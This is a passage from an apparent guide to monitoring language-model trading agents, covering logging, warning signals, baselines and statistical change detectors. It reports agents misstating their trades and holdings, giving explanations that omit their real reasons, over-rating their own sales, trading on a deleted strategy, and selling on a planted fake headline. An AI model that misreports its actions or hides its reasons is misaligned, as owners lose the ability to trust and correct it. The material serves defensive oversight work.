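The assumption that the agent stays the same is the hardest to meet. At the rate of suspected model changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, a six-year record would probably combine the results of several models. Waiting longer gives the reviewer more data, but much of it would come from models the agent no longer uses.

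### What a fault costs between reviews

If a fault makes an agent lose 5 basis points on every trade, and the agent makes 40 trades a day, each worth a tenth of the account, it loses 0.2 percent of the account a day. On a $1,000 account, that is 5 cents on each $100 trade, or $2 a day. The median trade in the second DX fleet lost more than 9 basis points, so 5 is not an extreme assumption.

After one trading week, the account is down about 1 percent. After a quarter of 63 trading days, 0.998⁶³ of it is left, a loss of 11.8 percent. If the owner relies on an annual validation, the loss can reach 39 percent. These figures assume the fault begins just after a review. A fault that begins halfway through the quarter costs about 6 percent by quarter's end.

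Even then, the quarterly review might miss the fault. If the account's value normally varies by 1 percent a day, chance alone moves it by about 8 percent over a quarter. A loss of 11.8 percent is unusual but falls just short of the 5 percent standard. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fault from profit alone, the reviewer would need about 155 trading days of data, or more than seven months.

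A monitor can detect a fault much faster if it measures something the fault affects more directly. For example, the agent may have started to get worse prices. The gap between the quote and the fill used to average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 basis points from trade to trade. The same calculation then gives (2.487 × 20 / 5)², or about 99 trades. The agent makes that many in two and a half days and loses 0.5 percent of the account. This only works if someone has set up a detector for that gap. Checking after every trade would also raise more false alarms than a single check, so a real detector would need a stricter threshold and somewhat more time.

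### What a periodic review does better

Comparing an agent with its own baseline does not show whether the baseline makes sense. All five models that traded actively in Wang's study preferred stocks with good news, so a monitor would have recorded this preference as normal. But a stock's news score had almost no relation to its return over the next five days (a correlation of 0.004). Wang also had two of the models trade without any headlines, and they earned about as much as before. It took an experiment to show that the strategy's premise was doubtful from the start.

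Reviewers can also test the monitoring itself. Wang's benchmark automatically checks for leaks of future information by replacing all market data after certain test days with random data. If this changes anything the agent saw up to a test day, later information must have leaked in. Wang tested the check by planting leaks. In the 2026 data, it missed every leak that lasted a single day, so a clean result would have been falsely reassuring. The agent made decisions only every fifth trading day, and none of the three test days was a decision day. After Wang moved the test days to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

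Rare events are easier to understand in a review of many past cases. Liquidations were rare in the second DX fleet, so the owner of one agent would see few or none. Across the whole fleet, Barton and colleagues found that 128 of the 205 liquidations came from agents that combined a momentum strategy, which buys what has been rising, with the highest trading-frequency setting. These agents held only about 11 percent of the positions. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. The data come from one company and don't prove that the setting caused the liquidations, but DX now has a specific combination to restrict or test.

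Reviewers can also use a backtest to study a crash without waiting for one. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February and 14 percent at its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to only 42 percent. They sold near the bottom even though all six models had training data from after 2020, which may have covered how the crash ended. After seeing this, an owner can decide in advance whether to let an agent sell that much in a falling market.

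The table compares a review with ongoing oversight, using the agent that loses 0.2 percent a day as the example.

| | Point-in-time review | Ongoing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The strategy's premises, the limits, the monitoring itself, and rare events across a long record | Orders, fills and positions as they happen, and departures from the baseline |
| What it misses | Anything that changes after the review | Faults that were already in the baseline, and patterns that no detector covers |
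| How late it finds a fault | Up to 63 trading days with quarterly reviews, or longer if the reviewers look only at profit | Seconds to days, depending on the detector and on how fast someone responds |
| Loss by then in the example | Up to 11.8 percent at the first quarterly review | About 0.5 percent with a detector that compares fills with quotes |
| Cost | Expert time for each review, plus market data and model fees | Data storage, software upkeep, people to answer alerts, and good trades lost to false alarms |

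## What to record and which signals to watch

A detector that compares fills with quotes needs saved copies of both. The broker has the orders and fills, but it usually doesn't have the prompt that led to them, and the agent's notes may be wrong. The owner therefore needs a log that connects what the model read with what happened in the account. Software can then calculate warning signals from the log while the agent trades.

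### The log entry for one decision

Suppose an agent with $1,000 in cash tries to buy 8 shares of ROAR and gets only 5. A complete entry for this turn would contain the following:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifiers and times | Turn 412, started 10:15:00, order sent 10:15:21 |
| Data shown to the model | The whole prompt, including a ROAR quote of $100.00 from 10:14:58, the $1,000 in cash and the agent's saved notes |
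| Model and prompt version | Model name requested, model name the provider returned, randomness setting, version of the prompt template |
| Settings in force | Version 3 of the owner's instructions, no order above $850, trade approval off |
| Model's response | The full text, including any reasoning, and the action "buy 8 ROAR" |
| Tool calls and results | Order simulation: no warnings. Order placement: accepted, order number 7781 |
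| Pre-trade check | Passed, with the value and the limit for each rule |
| Order | Buy 8 ROAR at $100.10 or less; 5 filled, 3 cancelled |
| Fill | 5 shares at $100.10, 10:15:23 |
| Resulting position | From the broker: 5 shares and $499.50 in cash |

The log should include the whole prompt because small details can change what the agent buys. In the second DX fleet, the prompt listed nine assets: the three with the biggest gains, the three with the biggest losses and the three most heavily traded. Barton and colleagues found that agents opened 46.5 percent of their positions in listed assets, compared with 8.9 percent expected from random picks. The agents chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which the prompt left out. Market conditions for the two were about the same, so a log of market prices alone could not explain the difference.

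Settings belong in the log with their units. The agent in *AllPath*, which trades a simulated account, had a strategy file with a target weight of 0.2, meaning 20 percent of the account, and a cap of "below 12", meaning 12 percent. Because 0.2 is below 12, the cap never applied. The agent found the mistake in its own nightly review, and the operator approved the correction. A log entry reading "position 0.2, limit 12" would have made the problem easy to spot.

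The log should record both the model name the software requested and the name the provider returned, although neither proves which model answered. Barton and colleagues describe how DX attached a hash of the prompt to each model call. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text.

Trading software should record each order before sending it, so that if the system crashes after sending, the record can still be matched with the fill. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of nine language-model agents that did this while trading a $100,000 simulated account for 102 trading days. The system also stored the response, model and cost of all 1,632 model calls, but it began saving the complete inputs only four days after launch, so nobody can rerun the earliest decisions exactly.

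The log also needs entries for rejected orders and turns in which the agent does nothing. A missed trade can come from a confused model, contradictory instructions, an outdated note or a pre-trade check that worked correctly, and a count of missed trades can't distinguish these causes. Each entry should include every message in the turn. One DX analysis went wrong because the software read only the last message of turns that contained five.

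These records take little storage. DX's first fleet processed about 70 billion tokens (word fragments) in 7.5 million turns, or about 9,300 tokens per turn. At that rate and four characters per token, an agent that runs every five minutes would produce about 11 megabytes a day, or 4 gigabytes a year. The agent should not be able to edit these files, because a faulty agent could overwrite the evidence of its fault.

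### Positions and profit come from the fills

Software can check the ROAR entry with one line of arithmetic:

position after = position before + shares bought − shares sold

Here, 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, which matches the broker's figure. If the agent wrote 8 in its note, the note is wrong.

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai et al., 2026) used this comparison to audit 13 language models that traded ten Chinese stocks in simulated accounts from March to June 2026. Qwen3 235B described its trades incorrectly at 25 percent of the points where it traded. Claude Haiku 4.5 made wrong or unverifiable claims about its holdings, costs, profit or cash at 49 percent of its trading points. DeepSeek V3.1 had no errors of either kind, and neither did GPT-6 Sol, a newer model tested separately. A low error rate can also mean that a model made few claims to check.

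Profit calculated from the agent's own notes would include the same errors. If the agent later sells all its ROAR, it might note "sold 8 at $103, made $24", when the fills show that it bought 5 shares for $500.50 and sold them for $514.50, a gain of $14 before fees. When an agent has bought at several prices, the software can match each sale with the oldest shares still held, as Feng and colleagues' code does. It must then subtract fees and any interest or funding payments, and exclude deposits, which raise the account's value but aren't profit. DX uses only profits rebuilt from fills to judge its experiments.

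A tool's reply doesn't prove that anything happened in the account. In one DX test, Barton and colleagues found that 14.9 percent of tool calls failed and returned error reports even though the connection had reported success. *AllPath* had a similar fault. The broker's server returned the standard code for a successful web request but no order number, and the software recorded the orders as "submitted". This used up five rules that could each fire only once, for trades that never existed. The operator found the mistake by reading the journal, and the software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

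Even a real order number proves only that the broker has the order. In another *AllPath* incident, the screen showed the order time, 16:27 on a Monday, as the fill time. The order filled at 09:34 on Tuesday, so for 17 hours the operator misunderstood what the account held. The log needs separate lines for connection, acceptance, fill and changed position, and the software should count a trade as done only when the account's position at the broker has changed.

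### A catalogue of signals

The table lists the main signals, the faults they can reveal and how soon a fault may become visible. The times apply when the agent trades several times a day and software checks the log continuously.

| Group | Signal | Fault it can reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account risk | Leverage multiplied by recent volatility | Position too large for current price swings | When the position opens |
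| Account risk | Distance to liquidation | Collateral running out | Minutes |
| Account risk | Drawdown | Losses from any cause | After the money is gone |
| Account risk | Position without a stop order | Failed protective order | Seconds after the fill |
| Order flow | Orders per hour | Lost notes, repeated purchases | Minutes |
| Order flow | Share of orders rejected | Wrong balance, broken tool | First few orders |
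| Order flow | Share cancelled or unfilled | Old prices, unrealistic price limits | Days |
| Order flow | Self-matches | Orders or agents working against each other | First match |
| Behaviour | Share of trades in each type of asset | Changed model, prompt or notes | About a day for a busy agent |
| Behaviour | Trade size compared with the owner's setting | Ignored or misread setting | First order, if it is far off |
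| Behaviour | Trades outside the mandate | Deleted strategy still in use, misread instruction | First such trade |
| Inputs | Age of prices, missing values | Broken data feed, slow model | Before the order |
| System health | Time since the last completed turn, tool errors, response time | Crash, outage, monitoring switched off | Minutes |

### Account risk

A stop order sells a position automatically if the price falls to a set level. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in the second DX fleet had no stop order, because the software had reached a limit on the number of triggers and did not retry. The agents' text would have been little help in finding this, since Barton and colleagues report that agents stated a stop and a profit target for about 83 percent of new positions. A detector has to check with the broker or exchange, right after each fill, that the stop order exists.

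Position limits can miss a risk when two assets move together. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that strongly favoured pairs of closely linked stocks and justified each stock separately. Suppose an agent puts 20 percent of the account into each of two equally volatile stocks whose returns have a correlation of 0.9. The pair is as risky as a single position of about 39 percent (20 × √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)). Both orders would pass a limit of 25 percent per stock, so the monitor needs to calculate risk for the whole account.

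### Order flow

The number of orders per hour is the quickest sign that an agent is repeating itself, for example because it has lost the note about its last purchase. How many is too many depends on the agent. In the first DX fleet, agents traded in 2.8 percent of turns at the lowest activity setting and 16.8 percent at the highest. With a turn every five minutes, those rates are about 8 and 48 trades a day, so 20 trades in a day would be a warning sign at the lowest setting but fewer than normal at the highest.

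Rejected orders do no direct harm, but a series of them may mean the agent is using an incorrect balance or a tool has failed. The *AllPath* software once tried for two and a half hours to close an option position and failed 18 times because a program it depended on had disappeared. It had already sold the related shares, so the account held only the option half of the combined position. A detector that counted failures per position would have caught the problem within a few attempts.

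Orders that never fill are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' system, 180 of 492 orders expired or were cancelled without filling. Partly for this reason, the account had an average of 56 percent of its money invested, compared with 79 percent in a simulation of the agents' intended trades. The account gained 5.0 percent and the simulation gained 12.2 percent. The simulation overstates what was possible because it assumed that every order filled. Still, an owner who looked only at the 5.0 percent might have blamed the choice of stocks when much of the shortfall came from execution.

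A self-match occurs when an owner's buy order trades against the same owner's sell order. It can happen when two of the owner's agents trade the same asset, or when one agent loses track of an open order and places another on the opposite side. The owner pays fees on both orders and ends up with the same position. Regulators may also suspect an attempt to fake trading activity. One self-match is enough to justify an alert.

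### Behaviour and obedience to the mandate

Software can check the numeric parts of a mandate on every order. In the first DX fleet, for example, agents at the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2 percent of their available ether per trade, while those at the highest spent about 95 percent. If an agent at the lowest setting spends half its available ether on a trade, that one order is enough to show that something is wrong.

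Other parts need a comparison with the strategy text. The software can save the text in force at each turn and check whether the agent's stated reason refers to it. This would have helped with the DX agent that traded for three weeks on a strategy its owner had deleted, because its stated reasons no longer matched anything in the current settings.

There is usually no single right choice of assets, so the monitor has to compare the agent's choices with the baseline. It can track what share of purchases goes to assets that have just risen, assets in the news, or the first few names in a list. A shift in these shares often has a technical cause, such as a new model version or a prompt that lists the assets in a different order.

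### Inputs and system health

A missing price can disable a safety rule without causing an error. In most programming languages, any less-than or greater-than comparison with the special value "not a number" counts as false. If a stock's price becomes "not a number", the rule "sell below $170" won't trigger. *AllPath*'s data feed once returned an invalid number as the previous day's closing price, and a check in the code caught it. Such a check should run before the model receives the data, since the model might invent a plausible price.

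Old prices can do similar damage. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, typically took over 240 seconds to reach a decision, even in its fastest configuration. If price changes build up with the square root of time, a typical move over four minutes is about a quarter of the typical hourly move. That is 8 basis points for the calmest assets in the second DX fleet and 45 for the most volatile. The log should record the age of the price when the order goes out, because a quote that was fresh at the start of the turn may be minutes old by then.

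For each news item an agent reads, the log should record the source and whether a second source confirms it. Wang and Saxena gave three current models a position in a stock and one fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models also sold everything after reading a real false press release, which wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. A large sale that depends on one unconfirmed story is reason enough for an alert, which software can raise before the order goes out.

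The simplest health signal is a heartbeat, a message the system sends at regular intervals to show it is running. *AllPath* added one after four strategies had stayed in draft mode for days. Their stop-loss rules were inactive, but every screen displayed the strategies as usual. The screen now shows the time of the last check or why checks have paused, and strategies without monitoring have a permanent label.

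### Position sizes that ignore volatility

The largest risk in the second DX fleet was its use of the same leverage in calm and volatile markets. This wasn't visible in any single trade and appeared only when Barton and colleagues compared thousands of positions. Median leverage was 5.0 in all six volatility groups, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the top group as in the bottom one.

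Volatility and leverage were practically uncorrelated (−0.001). Position sizes moved slightly in the wrong direction, from a median of $3,500 in the calmest group to $5,000 in the most volatile. An agent in the most volatile group would have needed leverage of about 0.9 (5 / 5.7) to keep the typical hourly swing in its collateral at the calmest group's level.

Larger price swings made the results worse even without liquidations. When Barton and colleagues excluded all 205 liquidated positions, the median loss grew from 8.5 basis points in the calmest group to 53.6 in the most volatile. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7 percent in the calmest group to 4.6 percent in the third, then stayed at around 4 percent, so liquidations don't always rise in proportion to volatility.

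A monitor can calculate this risk when a position opens by multiplying the position's leverage by the typical hourly price move over the previous day. For a single agent, the owner can also sort its last 30 positions by volatility and compare their leverage. If the leverage is always 5, the agent is ignoring volatility, and the owner doesn't need a statistical test to show it.

Each step up in the owner's risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4. When owners named a leverage in their strategy text, the agents followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84. An owner can therefore estimate much of this risk before the agent's first trade.

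### The settings behind most liquidations

Because the log recorded agents' settings, DX was able to trace 62 percent of the liquidations to momentum agents at the highest trading-frequency setting, which held about 11 percent of the positions. These figures imply that roughly 18 percent of those agents' positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 percent of all others.

The odds of liquidation were still about 22 times as high, with a margin of error from 13 to 37, when Barton and colleagues compared positions from the same day to check whether these agents had just traded on bad days. The group contained 70 different agents, so a few reckless ones can't account for the difference. DX sorted agents into 40 combinations of eight strategy types and five frequency settings, and the worst of 40 will look somewhat worse than it really is. But with 128 liquidations in one combination, chance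 is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

Averaging liquidations by strategy alone, or by frequency setting alone, would have weakened the signal by mixing the dangerous combination of the two with safer ones. The platform operator has to compare the combinations, because only the operator has records from enough agents.

DX also tested whether software could identify individual dangerous orders. Using 25 ordinary measurements, the software flagged the tenth of positions it rated riskiest, which included 57 of the 205 liquidations. Adding a small language model that read the same text as the agent raised this to 71. The small model added information only after it had read the order itself, so the test does not support warnings based on the situation before the agent decides. Nearly nine in ten flagged positions were never liquidated, and DX calls the result provisional.

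### Why behaviour changes show before profit does

The share of an agent's purchases that goes to a certain type of asset is a less noisy signal than profit. It depends mainly on the agent's decisions, while profit also depends on what the market does afterwards, which is the largest source of noise. Barton and colleagues conclude that such ratios can be interpreted after a day, while profits take weeks.

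An agent might normally choose assets at the top of a list for 8.9 percent of its purchases, but for 46.5 percent after a change of model. If it makes 20 purchases a day, about 9 would now come from the top of the list instead of the usual 2 or so. If purchases were independent and the agent had not changed, 9 or more would happen by chance on about one day in 40,000.

Now suppose the same change costs the agent 10 basis points per trade, and results normally vary by 1 percent from trade to trade. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss, the owner needs (2.487 × 100 / 10)², or about 620 trades, which is 31 days of trading. In practice it takes longer, because positions opened on the same day tend to rise and fall together. DX found that ignoring this made its margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow, and making up for that takes about six times as many trades.

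Purchases on the same day aren't fully independent either. An agent may buy one fast-rising coin five times, so a second day of data helps. The bigger limitation is that a change in behaviour may be harmless. The DX agents opened positions in assets that had just risen sharply about 2.5 times as often as they would have by choosing at random. Over the next four hours these positions lost 7 basis points on average, but the margin of error included zero, so the agents' preference was clear long before its effect on returns was.

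### The agent's written reasoning

Most models can explain a trade in writing, and the explanation sometimes reveals a fault that the orders don't. During DX's tests before its first launch, some agents treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again. This would have looked like ordinary activity in the order log, but their explanations included phrases such as "last trade was 6 ticks ago" (a tick is one turn).

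Numbers are the easiest part of an agent's explanation to check. Feng and colleagues took 750 explanations containing about 254,000 numbers and searched for each number in the data the agent had received. They traced 99.9 percent to the data or to a calculation from it, and only three numbers appeared to be invented. The strictest version of the search matched 96 percent of the numbers, but only 22 percent when they repeated it with data from a different day as a control. These agents had to fill in fixed forms with data that software had prepared, so an agent that writes freely might do worse.

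A report can have correct numbers and still make a poor argument. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models' reports cited their sources correctly and dealt with the most important facts. In a typical failure, the report justified buying a stock by its rising revenue and ignored large losses in the same document. About two thirds of the trading points had at least one such problem. GPT-6 Sol made no mistakes about its trades or account but still had these problems at 43 percent of its trading points. A fact may have influenced a decision without being mentioned in the report, so these figures describe the reports better than the decisions.

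It is also unclear how much these problems reduce returns. When the researchers replayed the accounts without the flagged trades, returns rose by 7.7 percentage points on average. But removing the same number of trades at random raised returns by 4.9 points, and the 7.7-point gain was within the range that random removal produced. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return of the 13 models even though 68 percent of its trading points had some kind of problem.

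An explanation can be accurate in every detail and still omit the real reason for a trade. DX swapped the names of tokens in recorded market situations. Barton and colleagues report that models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations referred only to market data. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) summarises earlier research in which agents' stated plans were plausible justifications that may not have caused their actions. In *TriEx* (2026), a study of language models playing games, explanations became less consistent with the facts and the chosen action as the situation grew more complex. Live markets are at least as complex, but no one has repeated that test on trading agents.

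Model developers publish little that helps an owner judge whether a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, reflects its actual reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety reports. An owner therefore can't use the developers' own figures to compare models on this point.

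An agent can also explain its reasoning faithfully and still make a bad trade if someone has manipulated its inputs. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that accepted an offer because the other side falsely claimed that supplies were scarce. The agent gave this claim as its reason, so its explanation would have scored well on a test of faithfulness. A trading agent that sells because of a fake headline would probably explain its decision just as faithfully.

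The DX fleet shows most clearly why careful language should not be treated as a sign of safety. Its developers tried to make agents calculate and state their liquidation distance, how far the price can move against a position before it is liquidated. For the five-to-one ROAR position, that distance was about 16 percent. The agents stated their liquidation distance in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes anyway. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the others.

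Stating the distance to liquidation probably didn't cause the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents mentioned it when planning an aggressive trade. For monitoring, the direction of the correlation matters more than its cause, because a rule that relaxed its limits whenever an agent discussed its liquidation risk would have relaxed them for the more dangerous group.

Agents are also poor judges of their own results. In Feng and colleagues' system, a reviewing agent rated 134 of 163 sales as correct. But the positions that agents chose to sell earned $800 and would have gained another $19,900 if the account had kept them. The market was rising, which makes many sales look premature, but positions sold by automatic stop orders would have gained only $700 more in the same period. Having several agents debate a trade does not reliably fix this. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*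 (2026) found that long debates could lower returns, even when a standard measure of reasoning quality was at its maximum, because the agents started agreeing with each other.

Written reasoning is still worth saving and searching. Software can flag a wrong balance, a deleted strategy or an invented rule, and a second language model can review some of the text. When given worked examples, GPT-6 Pro agreed with Liu and colleagues' human reviewers on 94 percent of judgements, and GPT-6 Astra on 92 percent. But a convincing explanation from the agent should never cancel an alert based on orders, fills or positions.

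### What published trading systems monitor

Anyone building on a published design will probably have to add most of these signals. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for language-model trading systems and found none with automated anomaly detection comparable to that of conventional quantitative trading. They looked mainly for detectors of market trouble, such as alerts on a volatility index. None of their nine criteria specifically covers comparing an agent's own behaviour with a baseline, so the review doesn't show how many designs do that.

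Five of the 15 designs received partial credit for noticing a crash early. FinMem, for example, trades less aggressively after losing money, and TradingAgents gauges market sentiment from news and other text. Only three received partial credit for reacting quickly, and no design received full credit for any of the four criteria on handling market stress.

These ratings cover only what the papers describe, and a running system may have controls that its paper omits. Wang and Saxena therefore also examined the seven designs with published code. They used a language model to search the files and checked disputed findings against the code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. Four lacked a component described in their paper or documentation, such as QuantAgent's risk agent.

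None of the seven contained code for sending orders to a broker, so they are closer to research prototypes than to finished trading agents. People still use them as a starting point. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, and it leaves order placement and hard limits to whoever connects it to a real account.

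## Telling a real change from market noise

Suppose an agent usually loses 2 basis points per trade to slippage, the gap between the quoted price and the price it gets, but today it loses 9. The broker may have started filling its orders at worse prices, or the market may just have been moving fast this morning. To tell the two apart, a detector needs a baseline for the signal's normal level and variation, and a rule for how far or how long the signal must depart from that baseline before it raises an alert.

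### Building the baseline

The baseline should come from a period when the agent had its current model, prompt and settings, and someone had checked that it was working properly. Paper trading can supply a baseline for the mix of assets an agent buys, but not for slippage if the simulator fills every order at the market price, as DX's did.

Without a clean test period, an owner can use the earliest healthy stretch of live trading as the baseline. Peng (2026) did this for thousands of Hyperliquid accounts in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*. Each baseline ended at the account's first lasting fall below 80 percent of its highest value to date, and covered at most half of the account's record.

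A short baseline causes more false alarms. The average of n independent observations is typically off by σ/√n, where σ is the signal's standard deviation, so a baseline of 25 observations is typically off by 0.2σ. With that error, a common version of the cumulative-sum detector described below raises a false alarm about every 190 observations, compared with every 465 when the baseline average is exact. With 100 observations in the baseline, the typical error falls to 0.1σ, and the detector raises a false alarm about every 350 observations.

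Most signals need a separate baseline for each agent. In the second DX fleet, lasting differences between agents accounted for 60 percent of the variation in leverage, so leverage that is normal for one agent could be alarming for another. A group average can also mainly reflect its busiest member. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), a company's paper on its own four agents, warns that any total for the fleet largely reflects one of them.

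A new agent has too little history for its own baseline, so the owner can start with the group's average and gradually give the agent's own record more weight:

baseline = (n × own average + c × group average) / (n + c)

Here n is the number of days the agent has traded, and c is the number of days it must trade before its own record counts as much as the group's. If c = 20 and an agent averages 6 basis points of slippage over its first 5 days while its group averages 2, its baseline is 2.8. Peng made a similar adjustment, but it had almost no effect because the accounts' own baselines were already close to the group's.

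The baseline also has to allow for market volatility. In the calmest sixth of the second DX fleet's positions, a typical hourly price move was 31 basis points, so 10 basis points of slippage was about a third of a typical move. In the most volatile sixth, the same slippage was 6 percent of a typical move. Dividing slippage by recent volatility makes it comparable across calm and volatile markets. The owner shouldn't do this with measures of account risk, because it can hide real changes in risk. The DX agents' collateral swung about six times as much in volatile markets as in calm ones, but dividing those swings by volatility would have shown only a constant leverage of five.

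Normal behavior can also depend on what has just happened. An agent told to buy when prices fall will buy more on a day when the whole market falls. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how a model responds to what came before, not just in its average output. A monitor for this agent would compare today's purchases with those on earlier days when prices fell by a similar amount.

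### Keeping a slow fault out of the baseline

Many owners use a rolling baseline, such as the last 20 days, so a slow fault becomes part of the baseline. If slippage rises by 0.05σ a day, today's figure is only about 0.5σ above the average of the previous 20 days, no matter how long the rise continues. After 60 days, it would be 3σ above a fixed baseline.

A fixed baseline, by contrast, flags every legitimate change as a fault. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports both problems in simulated groups of language-model agents. Fixed limits raised alarms when the agents learned new facts, while updating limits missed an agent that turned harmful slowly enough. The researchers suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off.

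The owner can reduce the problem by keeping both baselines. The updating baseline adjusts to ordinary changes in the market, while the frozen one is saved when someone approves the agent. Comparing the two shows how far "normal" has moved since the last approval. New data should enter the updating baseline only after a week or two, and only from days without an unresolved alert. The frozen baseline should change only after a person has found and recorded the reason for the shift, such as a planned switch to a new model.

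### Choosing a test

| Test | Fault it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-sigma limit | Large and sudden | A trade ten times the usual size |
| Cumulative sum | Small but lasting | Fills that cost 5 basis points more than before |
| Exponentially weighted average | Small or slowly growing | The model takes longer and longer to respond |
| Population stability index | A different mix with a similar average | A new model prefers other types of assets |
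| Adaptive window (ADWIN) | Abrupt, in a signal with very many observations | Tool calls start failing after an update |
| E-values | Lasting, in a comparison that people check often | A share of purchases that the owner reads every morning |

Several of these tests start by converting each observation x into its distance from the baseline average μ, measured in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

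The three-sigma test raises an alert when z is above 3 or below −3. If the observations are independent and normally distributed, this happens by chance about once in 370 observations. The test checks each observation separately, so ten days in a row at 2σ wouldn't trigger it.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small departures until they amount to strong evidence. For an increase, the formula is

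S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

and the detector raises an alert when S_t exceeds h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and owners usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days doesn't delay the response to a later fault. A second sum, which uses −z_t, detects decreases.

In this invented example, an agent's average daily slippage has a baseline of 2 basis points and a standard deviation of 5. On day 4, its broker starts sending orders to a worse trading venue, which adds about 5 basis points, or one standard deviation. The following table shows the sums with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The last column is for the weighted-average test explained below.

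| Day | Slippage (basis points) | z | Cumulative sum | Weighted average of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.8 | 5.5 (alert) | 1.05 (alert) |

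The three-sigma test would have raised an alert only on a day with more than 17 basis points of slippage, and the worst day had 12. The cumulative sum raised an alert on the seventh day of the fault.

The sum was last at zero on day 3, so the change probably began on day 4, and the owner can check the log for what happened then. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives a formula for the new average: μ + σ(k + S/N), where N is the number of days since the sum was last at zero. Here it gives 2 + 5 × (0.5 + 5.5/7), or 8.4 basis points.

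After fixing a fault, the owner can restart the sum at h/2 instead of zero in case the repair didn't work. According to the same chapter, this shortens the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

### The exponentially weighted average

This test, often called EWMA, tracks an average in which older observations count for less and less:

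E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_(t−1)

The exponentially weighted moving average chart raises an alert when its average, E_t, is more than L × √(λ/(2 − λ)) from zero. The last column of the slippage table uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, which put the limit at 0.98. The average crossed that limit on day 10, the same day the cumulative sum crossed its own.

A small λ gives the average a long memory and suits small shifts. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the best values of λ for a detector with one false alarm per 500 observations. These values are about 0.05 for a shift of half a sigma, 0.12 to 0.15 for one sigma and 0.36 for two. The average also estimates the signal's current level, so it is convenient to plot on a dashboard.

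### How long each test takes

The textbook chapter gives the average number of observations before an alert for each test:

| Shift in the average | Three-sigma limit | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Weighted average (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

For a one-sigma shift, the cumulative sum detects the change about four times as fast as the three-sigma limit and raises slightly fewer false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci set a limit of the three-sigma type and the weighted average to the same rate of one false alarm per 500 observations. The average delay was then 54.6 observations for the limit and about 11 for the weighted average, roughly a fivefold difference.

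The fixed limit detects shifts of three sigma or more faster than a cumulative sum does, and the textbook chapter notes that factories often run both. The owner of a trading agent can do the same, but the two tests together will raise more false alarms than either would alone.

All these figures assume independent, normally distributed observations and a baseline whose average and standard deviation are known exactly, but trading data meet none of these conditions.

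### Comparing whole distributions

An agent's average can stay the same while its behaviour changes. If it used to buy $100 of an asset each time and now alternates between $10 and $190, its average trade is still $100. The population stability index, which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models, compares the share of observations in each category now (a) with the share in the baseline (b):

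PSI = sum over categories of (a − b) × ln(a/b)

Suppose 60 percent of an agent's purchases used to be large cryptocurrencies, 30 percent small ones and 10 percent stocks. After a model change, the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The three terms of the population stability index are 0.08, 0 and 0.22, which add up to 0.30. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a major change.

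These conventions come from banks with thousands of customers in each comparison. With ten categories, a large baseline and only 40 new purchases, the index averages more than 0.2 by chance alone. An empty category makes the formula infinite, so software usually adds a small amount to each share. For small samples, a chi-squared test is safer because it accounts for the number of observations. Rath proposes a chi-squared test for how often an agent calls each of its tools. For numbers such as trade sizes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new distributions without needing categories.

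### The adaptive window

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own comparison period. It keeps a window of recent observations and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by too much, it reports a change and drops the older part. In the basic version, for values between 0 and 1, the difference must exceed

√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

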